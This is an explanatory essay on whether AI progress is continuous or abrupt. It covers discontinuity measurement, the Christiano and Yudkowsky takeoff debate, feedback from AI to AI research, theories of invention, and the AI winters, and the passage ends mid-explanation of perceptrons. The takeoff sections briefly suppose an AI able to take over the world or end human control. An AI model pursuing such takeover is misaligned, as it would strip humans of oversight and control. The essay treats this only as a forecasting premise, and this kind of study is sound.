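# Steady or sudden: the historical record of progress in artificial intelligence

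## What counts as steady or sudden progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as playing board games, recognising objects in photographs, translating text and writing programs. Researchers began the field in the 1950s and have since measured how well machines do many of these tasks. Scores have risen, but historians of technology, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether each system improved a little on the one before or whether quiet periods ended in leaps that nobody outside the laboratory could have foreseen.

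Whether progress is steady or sudden matters for planning, because a ministry or a company can use past results to predict what AI systems will do in three years only if the trend continues. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives extrapolation as a reason for studying what it calls continuity. It distinguishes continuity from speed, since fast progress can follow a predictable curve and slow progress can include unexpected breakthroughs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that advanced AI arriving in a large jump would arguably come sooner than predicted, shift power more and be more dangerous. In that case, researchers would do better to work on preparation and warning than on predicting when current trends will reach human ability. The matter remains open, and the Australian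 Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a government page on an international expert review, lists a slowdown, a plateau and continued progress among the possible paths to 2030.

### Basic terms

Many of the systems in this history are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means adjusting those strengths, usually over many examples, so that the network's outputs improve. Researchers call the trained network a model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

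A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is typically the share of tasks it completes. This gives a rough ranking, but *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that a sudden gain of 20 points may reflect one new skill that unlocked many similar problems. The frontier is the best performance any system has reached by a given date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, normally includes a model in its frontier series only if it scored higher than every earlier release.

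Games allow a different kind of score because players can compete against each other. The Elo rating, familiar from chess, measures playing strength on a scale where a lead of *d* points gives expected odds of 10^(*d*/400) to one, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, a lead of 200 means about three to one, and every further 120 points roughly doubles the odds. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400, because the scale has no true zero (Lewis, 2026, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*).

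### Capability, effects and surprise

Someone who calls AI progress sudden may mean that AI's abilities jump, that its effects on the world jump, or that the change surprises observers. People often conflate these claims, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

A sudden jump in capability can have little effect. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was far larger than the earlier trend in ship sizes implied, by AI Impacts' measurements, but it ran at a loss for years and shipping went on much as before. Steady improvement, in turn, can have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Suppose that a translation program makes slightly fewer mistakes every year. For a long time, correcting its drafts costs more than commissioning a human translation. Then one year it costs less, customers switch within months, and translators' income falls sharply even though the program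 improved at a steady rate. In chess, AI Impacts found that the rating of the best program rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever getting ten years ahead of its trend, yet during that period programs passed the level at which a human champion could still hope to win.

Surprise is separate from both. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, an essay on the vocabulary of this debate, shows this with two simple mathematical examples. Rounding a steadily growing number to the nearest whole number produces a series of jumps, but anyone who has seen a few of them can predict the next. An S-shaped curve has no jumps, but it is hard to extrapolate from data that ends before the bend.

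Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that progress may look gradual in hindsight, to people who know which quantity to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. His objection appears in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about his dispute with another writer on AI risk. A smooth chart drawn years later is thus good evidence about capability but rather weak evidence about what observers expected. Surprise also depends on the observer's position. An advance that a group has seen coming for a year may shock outsiders, meaning anyone without access to the group's unpublished results.

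### Level jumps and changes of rate

Any claim about a jump in capability needs a baseline trend, the line or curve a researcher fits to past records to predict the next one. Records can depart from this trend through a level jump, a one-off step above it after which the old rate may resume. They can also depart through a change of rate, a lasting change in how fast records improve. A change of rate can happen with or without a level jump.

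Statisticians who study the effect of an event on a series of measurements put both into one equation. In the form that *Time series analysis for psychological research* gives, with lighter notation and the random error left out, it reads:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*J* + *b*₃*s*

Here *y* is the measured quantity and *t* is time. *J* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and *s* is 0 until the event and the time since it afterwards. The baseline trend starts at *b*₀ and rises by *b*₁ a year, *b*₂ is the jump in level, and *b*₃ is the change in the yearly rate.

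A jump in level and a change in rate have quite different consequences for planning. If a series rises by 10 units a year, a one-time jump of 30 units brings every later milestone forward by three years. If the rate instead doubles to 20 units a year, the series is also 30 units ahead of the old trend after three years, but it is 100 units ahead after ten, and the gap keeps growing.

When a startling system first appears, an observer can measure how far it is above the trend, but not yet whether the trend itself has steepened. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains that interrupted time series analysis needs at least two measurements on each side of an event, because one point has no slope. A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor set a temperature record that AI Impacts calculated was 140 years ahead of trend, and later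 records rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. Epoch AI allows for the same combination in AI by fitting separate lines to models with and without training in extended reasoning.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

Units of ship tonnage, temperature and chess rating do not compare with each other, so AI Impacts converts jumps into time. A discontinuity, in this sense, is how far a new record lies above the baseline trend, divided by the trend's yearly progress:

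discontinuity = (new record − predicted record) ÷ yearly progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a record of 800 appears five years later. On trend, the record would have been 610 by then, so the new one is 190 units higher than expected. At 2 units a year, those 190 units would have taken 95 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

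Because of that subtraction, if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in one day, the discontinuity is zero. A record counts only if it comes early, no matter how abrupt it looks.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If progress had been running at 20 units a year, the trend would have predicted 700, and the same record of 800 would have been only five years early. A gain that takes a fast-moving field a few years can therefore count as a discontinuity of a century in a slow one. The assumed shape of the curve matters too. If the researcher treats the 2 units a year as the latest stage of exponential growth, at a third of one percent a year, the discontinuity falls from 95 years to about 81.

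AI Impacts makes such choices by rule and, where the rules don't decide, by judgement. It treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and it takes the rate as the average between the first and last records of the relevant period. It requires at least two earlier records to call anything a discontinuity. When records start to come faster, it waits for two fast ones in a row before adopting the new rate, so the start of a lasting speed-up can be counted as one or two discontinuities. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls one robust only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure, since a point off the line through sparse, scattered data is not very surprising. AI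 Impacts applied these rules to 38 technological trends, most of them far older than AI.

### Scale, sampling and unpublished work

Even with an agreed method, the same events can look steady or sudden. The table shows results for a hypothetical program that labels photographs and halves its error rate every year. The last column gives the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. This scale does not bunch scores near 0 or 100 percent.

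| Year | Errors (%) | Correct (%) | Gain in points | Halvings of error so far | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 36 | – | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 32 | 68 | 32 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 16 | 84 | 16 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 8 | 92 | 8 | 3 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 4 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 5 | 3.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 6 | 4.60 |

On a linear scale, progress slows from 32 points in the first year to 1 point in the last. On a logarithmic scale of errors, it is constant. The log-odds rise by 1.33 in the first year and then settle to about 0.70 a year. None of these scales is right for every purpose. The last two years bring little benefit to somebody who checks every label by hand, but they cut accidents by three quarters for an operator if each mistake means an accident.

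The choice of scale can also create or remove a discontinuity. Suppose the record in year 4 had been 1 percent errors instead of 4. On the logarithmic scale, this is three halvings in one year, a discontinuity of two years. On log-odds, with the average rate from years 0 to 3 as the baseline, the discontinuity is about 1.1 years. On the linear scale, the new system gained 7 points, compared with an earlier average of almost 19 a year, so the record is behind the earlier trend. AI Impacts guarded against this problem when it examined AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012. It tried the plain error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead on any of them. But it had only two years of earlier contest results, and ten years seems a coarse threshold for a field that moves this fast, because a program that cut errors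 to a quarter of the expected level, as in the invented case, would fall far short of it.

The interval between measurements has a similar effect. If someone tests the invented program only in years 0, 3 and 6, the success rate jumps from 36 to 92 percent in a single step, because the chart leaves out the two intermediate systems that would have made the climb look gradual. *Continuity assumptions* compares this to a steep slope that looks like a cliff from a distance. Calculating the discontinuity in years partly corrects for this, since three halvings in three years are still on trend, but only if the analyst already knows the yearly rate.

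Outsiders see progress only when a developer chooses to publish it. If the laboratory behind the program publishes its results for years 0 and 1, withholds the next three, and publishes again in year 5, its own staff see errors halve every year. But outsiders see the frontier stuck at 32 percent errors for four years and then a fall to 2 percent. The discontinuity on the logarithmic scale is zero, yet the result would astonish an outsider who had taken the silence for a stall. Frequent releases can instead make progress look faster than it is. Lewis imagines a company that holds a much stronger model in reserve. On a chart that counts records broken, one big release adds a single step, while a hundred small upgrades leading to the same model look like an unprecedented burst of progress. As one check against this, Epoch AI fills in the days between records with a straight line, so that a busier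 release schedule does not by itself look like faster improvement.

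## Theoretical reasons to expect smooth or abrupt progress

Much of the theory about the pace of AI progress comes from a debate about hypothetical systems. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project would leap far ahead of the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano revived and extended the case for gradual progress in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), and Yudkowsky answered him in 2021. "Takeoff" here means the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than people. The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across most intellectual tasks. But the disputed mechanisms should also leave traces in ordinary performance records, so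 researchers can test them against past data.

### Competition and the slightly worse version

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He reasons that if a developer can raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have profited by spending half as much on an AGI that merely transformed the world. Competitors would therefore build a weak version as soon as it was worth having, and then improve it step by step.

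On this account, the size of a jump depends on whether the first version appears before or after the point when the technology would be a big deal. Christiano thought Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program, had arrived somewhat before that point. In 2021 he called it a radically better demonstration than earlier coding assistants but still not useful. He guessed that its income would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

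*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018), a review of eleven arguments for a jump, uses a hypothetical example to show how a technology's performance can jump while its value for money hardly changes. Suppose that current guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that guns would become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on the faster gun, so buyers would get a much better but much more expensive weapon. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they were discontinuous in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. If this argument is right, jumps should be rarer in value for money than in technical measures.

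The argument for smooth progress depends on a field already receiving heavy investment. Christiano expects a newcomer with a large budget to gain ground quickly in a field where few people have tried. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, he attributed fast progress in the board game Go to extremely low earlier investment. He would therefore plot a program's strength against research spending as well as time. A result far above the trend over time may be close to the trend when plotted against spending.

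Yudkowsky replies that even a well-funded field can contain approaches that nobody else is exploring. People were spending heavily on vehicles when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor, but few were working on the same designs. Total spending on AI could likewise reach trillions of dollars while one small group pursued the idea that mattered. Christiano doubts that a technique could help with general problem-solving but be useless for the work that everyone in machine learning already does. Testing these views properly would require counting how many groups were pursuing the same approach before each advance, as well as measuring the field's total budget.

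### Systems made of many parts

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, citing research which finds that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements. One AI team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, coming in fewer and larger packages than progress elsewhere. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he also says that no academic field is lumpy when judged by how often researchers cite each paper. Citations measure a paper's influence on other researchers, though, so they are only indirect evidence about leaps in performance.

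A toy case shows why adding up small parts gives smooth progress. Suppose a system's performance is the sum of 100 parts, each worth one unit. Doubling one part raises the total from 100 to 101. If engineers double ten parts a year, performance rises by ten units a year. For a single part to cause a discontinuity of ten years' progress, it would have to add 100 units at once, and so become 101 times as good.

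Now suppose that the system works only when all 100 parts are present. The number of finished parts rises steadily, but performance stays at zero until the last part produces the whole gain. The discontinuity in years has no finite value, because the formula divides by the earlier yearly progress, which was zero. AI Impacts leaves such starts from zero out of its count, since every new product has one.

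Many real systems lie between these extremes. A task might have 100 steps that must all succeed, with each step failing independently of the others. If the chance of failure at each step starts at 8 percent and halves every year, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.02 percent to 1.7, 13, 37, 61 and 78 percent in successive years. Each step improves at a constant pace, but the chance of completing the task stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply.

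Hanson also argues from probability in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023). He writes that very lumpy advances are rare, as are techniques that broadly improve abilities and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A technique with all three properties must be rarer still. If the properties were independent and each had a probability of one in ten, the combination would have a probability of one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, since a single idea that unlocked many mental skills would be both lumpy and broadly useful.

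### Thresholds and single ideas

Yudkowsky thinks that some important steps in AI will resemble the all-or-nothing case. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates a threshold with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. At first, each pull raised the neutron level to a new steady value. After a further pull of twelve inches, the level kept doubling every two minutes until the group shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

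The pull had raised the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, from just below 1 to just above it. At *k* = 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At *k* = 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The example shows that a tiny change in a cause can have an enormous effect, but it does not show that AI has such a threshold. We would need to check the historical records to see whether aircraft range had one.

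Yudkowsky argues that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the final performance. Few of the techniques in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, were new, yet Yudkowsky says, and Christiano disputes, that it broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky also asks which company had 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. This example is weaker evidence because a slightly better shop can take most of the customers, so it may reflect a jump in effects without a jump in capability.

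Christiano accepts that a project may make no progress until someone tells its members about a missing technique. He thinks this happens all the time to individual projects but rarely at the frontier, where teams have already made the easy improvements. AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm whose discovery would bring most of the gain at once. It replies that people have invented many simple things, but discontinuities are rare. To expect a jump, one would need a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other simple inventions.

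Both positions are hard to test if their supporters state them loosely. Yudkowsky points out that people can always find a precursor in hindsight. For example, the Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The prediction that a worse version of a technology will come first is informative only if it specifies how much worse and how much earlier. Christiano objects that Yudkowsky counts past surprises in his favour without having predicted them. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two. They could not agree on a bet about Codex's income, but they later found a testable disagreement about the mathematics olympiad.

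### Apes and humans

Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain, but they cannot build even crude spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small genetic change to an ape brain unlocked many skills at once, including some, such as nuclear physics, that had played no part in natural selection. His 2013 report adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, but it counts against the idea that every further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more work.

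Christiano replies that evolution did not select apes for usefulness. A quantity can change abruptly when nothing is optimising it, but AI developers will aim at usefulness from the start. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to superior individual brains. It also considers whether the growth of the human brain implies that adding hardware to AI would bring large gains. If hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI approached human ability.

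Yudkowsky argues that evolution's aims do not matter, because the existence of humans shows that a small change to some possible minds can bring very broad ability, and AI developers may come across such a design too. This is a fair inference about what is possible, but a single case is weak evidence of how often such steps occur. Christiano's reply can be tested against data, though, since it implies that jumps should cluster in measures that developers were not trying to improve.

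### Arguments about reaching human level

AI Impacts also examined reasons to expect a jump when AI matches people. One is that a finished program can run on many machines at once, which might suddenly increase the total amount of intelligence in the world. But this is true of any software, and when a new audio player spreads to millions of computers, it replaces a slightly worse player on each. Copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it would create one.

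Uneven skills could cause a jump in a different way. A self-driving car isn't safe enough for the roads until it has every skill that driving requires, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. Cycling could then quickly become much safer. People often soften such jumps by using a machine's stronger skills early, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this isn't always possible. A human driver can't use a computer's speed, for example.

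Machines even slightly better than people might have a large effect on an economy that runs on human work. AI Impacts doubts that this creates a sharp threshold, since people differ in skill and a machine will overtake them at different times on different tasks. None of the eleven arguments convinced the group that a large jump was more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, though it considered the question open. Its estimate of how often technologies make such jumps was provisional, because it had not finished its investigation and had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

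### Feedback from AI to AI research

AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. Early systems shorten this work a little, as *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains, while later ones that do most of the research could shorten it a great deal. Some laboratories now try to measure this effect. In a simple model, *C* is capability, *t* is time in years, and the yearly gain is proportional to capability raised to a power *p*:

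d*C*/d*t* = *a* × *C*^*p*

Here *a* is a positive constant. The power *p* combines two opposing effects, since a better system does more research but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. For other values, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. When *p* is below 1, the doublings therefore become longer. When *p* is above 1, they shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Starting from capability *C*₀, the equation reaches infinity after

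*T* = 1 ÷ [(*p* − 1) × *a* × *C*₀^(*p* − 1)]

The table compares four values of *p*, with *a* chosen so that the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| Power *p* | First four doublings (months) | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | Diverges after about 15 years |
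| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Diverges after 24 months |

No real system reaches infinity, and the equation would stop being accurate once chips, electricity or slow experiments limited progress. But the last row shows that continuous progress can be fast. Capability reaches eight times its starting level after 21 months, and all later doublings happen in the remaining three months, with the tenth taking about 17 hours.

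This case also shows one reason discontinuities are hard to measure. Against a fixed baseline of one doubling a year, the record is 1.25 years ahead of trend at 21 months. By the twelfth doubling it is just over ten years ahead, enough for AI Impacts to call it a substantial discontinuity, even though the curve contains no jump.

Christiano expects feedback roughly like that in the last row. He describes AI that doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again three months later. In his view, AI will overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, so the early doublings should take around a year. A system that needed a month to improve itself drastically would appear years before one that needed a day.

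Yudkowsky answers that mediocre self-improvement might precede the powerful kind by only a month, or even an hour. The reactor shows how this could happen. In its equation *p* is 1, but *a* is negative when *k* is below 1 and positive when *k* is above 1. A smooth change in the design can therefore turn a process that dies out into one that grows.

He also describes a case in which feedback dies out. Suppose the return on research effort is the natural logarithm of that effort. An effort of 1,000 units returns 6.908 units, and adding those to the original effort raises the next return only to 6.915. AI Impacts is similarly cautious about feedback in general, because feedback loops are common and rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate events.

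An accelerating trend can stop accelerating, as growth in world output did. According to rough estimates in Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling of output after the year 0 took 1,000 years. The next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. After that, doublings took longer again.

### Predictions for a series of records

Christiano's best-known prediction is that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI ends human control of the world, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. Normal growth before then would therefore not refute his view.

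Economic output can jump even when AI progress does not, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. A reply to that essay treats total output as the sum of AI output and a constant human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. The economy also roughly doubles over the four years before that, so tripling is the borderline for Christiano's prediction. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 12.5 percent of human output. The economy has then grown by just 12.5 percent in the preceding four years, even though AI output has grown at a constant exponential rate.

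Performance records are therefore a more direct test of whether capability jumps.

| Evidence | Gradual view | Abrupt view |
|---|---|---|
| Records in crowded, well-funded fields | Close to the baseline trend, with many small gains | Occasional large gains from unusual prototypes |
| Records in neglected fields | Jumps possible when a rich newcomer arrives | Jumps possible |
| Measures that developers try to improve | Smoother than measures that nobody targets | Jumps possible here too, at a threshold or after a key idea |
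| Earlier versions of an advance | Almost as good, often years earlier | Similar components but much worse performance |
| Passage through the human range | Slow on many tasks | Sometimes very quick |
| AI-assisted research | Doublings that shorten over several visible steps | Perhaps no visible steps before very fast improvement |

Evidence from crowded fields is more useful than evidence from neglected ones, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both allow for jumps in neglected fields. But a single jump in a crowded field would not refute Christiano, who gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. A smooth record is also limited evidence against Yudkowsky, because he allows that the decisive technology might at first bring no large gain on established tasks but improve much faster on others that few people were measuring.

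## How historians of technology explain invention

Historians and sociologists argued about whether progress is gradual or sudden long before AI researchers did. The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into invention, innovation (bringing the new technology to market) and diffusion (its spread). Scholars have studied invention by far the least of the three, according to *The structure of invention* (2007). In the 1920s and 1930s, a small group of American writers, including William Ogburn, Abbott Payson Usher and S. C. Gilfillan, developed several early theories of invention. They were reacting against the belief that new machines come from the minds of a few geniuses.

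### Invention as accumulation

Gilfillan, a sociologist, studied the development of the ship from the floating log onwards. He concluded that an important invention is an accumulation of small details, with no clear beginning or end. In 1935 he estimated that an average of 176 years passed between the first idea for an invention and the first working machine or patent. Practical use came 24 years later, commercial success 14 years after that, and important use after another 12. Someone who noticed each working machine would therefore have had about 50 years' warning, on average, before the invention reached important use. But these averages describe inventions that eventually succeeded, and the same observer would also have seen many machines that never did.

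Usher, an economic historian, left more room for leaps. In *A History of Mechanical Inventions* (1929, revised 1954), he described invention in four steps: someone perceives a problem, circumstances bring together the materials for a solution, an act of insight produces the solution, and the inventor critically revises it. James Watt's work on the steam engine fits this sequence. Existing engines wasted heat by cooling the cylinder at every stroke, and Watt had a model of one to repair. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, but his first commercial engines did not run until 1776. In Usher's view, a major invention combines many such insights, usually from many people, so a series of small leaps can look like smooth progress over a long period.

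George Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) makes the broadest claim for continuity, arguing that every new artefact descends from earlier ones. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831, for example, had a rocking beam like a steam engine's. Basalla's evidence mostly concerns form and ancestry, though, and a machine can closely resemble its predecessor while performing far better. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a discontinuity in performance.

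### What simultaneous invention shows

If inventions grow out of shared materials, several people should often arrive at the same one. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. According to the technology writer Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Five people had a claim to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds the condition that enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem.

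The list of simultaneous inventions is less conclusive than it looks. It counts Claude de Jouffroy and Robert Fulton as simultaneous inventors of the steamboat, but Jouffroy's ran in 1783 and Fulton's in 1807, 24 years later. Their designs also differed, and a historian who describes an invention more loosely will credit more people with inventing it.

Chance can also produce many coincidences. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The number of hands on any apple approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability that exactly *k* people choose it is:

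*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻¹ ÷ *k*!

Suppose a thousand investigators each reach at random for one of a thousand apples, which represent possible inventions. Nobody chooses about 368 of the apples, one person chooses each of another 368, and two or more people choose each of the remaining 264. Of the apples that are picked, 42 percent are chosen by more than one person, yet more than a third of the crop stays on the tree. Multiple invention can thus be common even when no particular invention is inevitable. With three thousand people, only about 50 apples would remain, so the number of investigators matters a great deal.

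Ogburn and Thomas themselves thought that inventions could not be known in advance. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that the ingredients were available and that more than one person saw how to combine them, but it does not show that anyone else could have predicted the result or its date. Thomas Edison had 23 predecessors in making incandescent bulbs, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, which also says that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history more than once. A well-informed person in the 1870s could reasonably have expected a practical lamp, but could not have based that expectation on a list that historians compiled later.

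### Radical inventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that accumulation explains only part of the record. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he calls a radical new idea without clear precedent a macroinvention, and a small improvement to an existing technique a microinvention. Microinventions bring most productivity gains, but their returns would eventually diminish without macroinventions to open new fields. One of his examples is the hot-air balloon of 1783. People had had cloth, paper and fire for centuries, so the availability of these materials does not explain why the balloon appeared when it did.

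Mokyr's categories, however, describe how new an idea is, and a new kind of machine often works badly at first. A macroinvention may not improve measured performance until years of microinventions have refined it. A large jump in performance may also come from using a familiar idea on a larger scale.

Edward Constant's *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) explains how engineers can abandon a technology that still works. Constant calls it a "presumptive anomaly" when science implies that the existing system will fail under future conditions, or that a different one will do much better. By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory suggested that streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, where propellers would lose efficiency. Piston engines were still improving, so their performance records did not show this problem.

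Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle then invented the jet engine independently, as Brian Potter notes in an essay that (Roughly) Daily reposted. Neither came from an established maker of aircraft engines. The turbojet is therefore both a simultaneous invention and, for Constant, a technological revolution. An engineer could not have predicted it by extrapolating the records of piston engines. The theory gave reason to expect that something would replace the propeller, but no reliable way to predict when.

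In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied the cement, airline and minicomputer industries and found long periods of small improvements interrupted by occasional breakthroughs. Some breakthroughs built on the skills of existing firms, while others made those skills obsolete and tended to come from newcomers. This evidence is closer to a performance record than Mokyr's or Constant's. But any uneven series contains some unusually large steps, and three industries are a small sample.

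David Edgerton objects that histories of first inventions mislead readers about when people use a technology. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that old machines and methods remain important long after new ones appear. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, for example, took more than 600,000 horses, decades after the arrival of the motor lorry. The schools may disagree partly because they start their histories at different dates. The same technology can look gradual in a history that begins with the first prototype and sudden in one that begins with the first great success.

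### Were the AI winters real breaks?

AI researchers' histories of their field usually describe booms followed by "winters", when funding and interest collapsed. The historian Thomas Haigh questions part of this story in a five-part history of AI since 1955. He announced the final part in *History of AI* (2025).

Many accounts date a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. The sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières accept in *Neurons spike back* (2018) that it happened. Between 1964 and 1974, groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the AI research money from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 1970s several of their big projects lost support, including a Stanford robot and a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill helped end public funding for AI in Britain in 1973.

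In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh uses membership figures to dispute the claim that AI went through a winter in the 1970s. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership grew roughly 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and about 23 percent a year during it. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

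These findings are compatible because Cardon and colleagues describe the finances of a few famous laboratories, while Haigh counts members of a much wider community. He suggests that AI researchers remember the winter because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. However, membership measures interest in AI rather than how well its programs worked.

Haigh does think the winter that began in the late 1980s was real. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC said that one such program and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few firms could afford that. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached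 its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

At least one insider had described this collapse in advance. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel that within five years military projects and start-ups might fail, and researchers might rename their work to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He presented this as an unlikely worst case, but much of it happened by the end of the decade.

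Technical progress continued during the slump, partly under other names. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group built speech recognition on the probability that one word follows another, which it estimated from large collections of text. By 1984 its system could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could take dictation, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, so a historian who follows only work with that label sees a winter in years when speech recognition steadily improved.

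### The return of neural networks

Neural networks were out of favour for longer. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, which connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in AI, analysed the limits of such single-layer networks in 1969. Most AI researchers at the time favoured symbolic AI, which gives the computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

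One task that defeats a single layer is "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A simple unit gives 1 when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs, *w*₁ and *w*₂ their weights, and *θ* a threshold. To give 0 when both inputs are 0, the threshold must not be negative. To give 1 for either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are 1.

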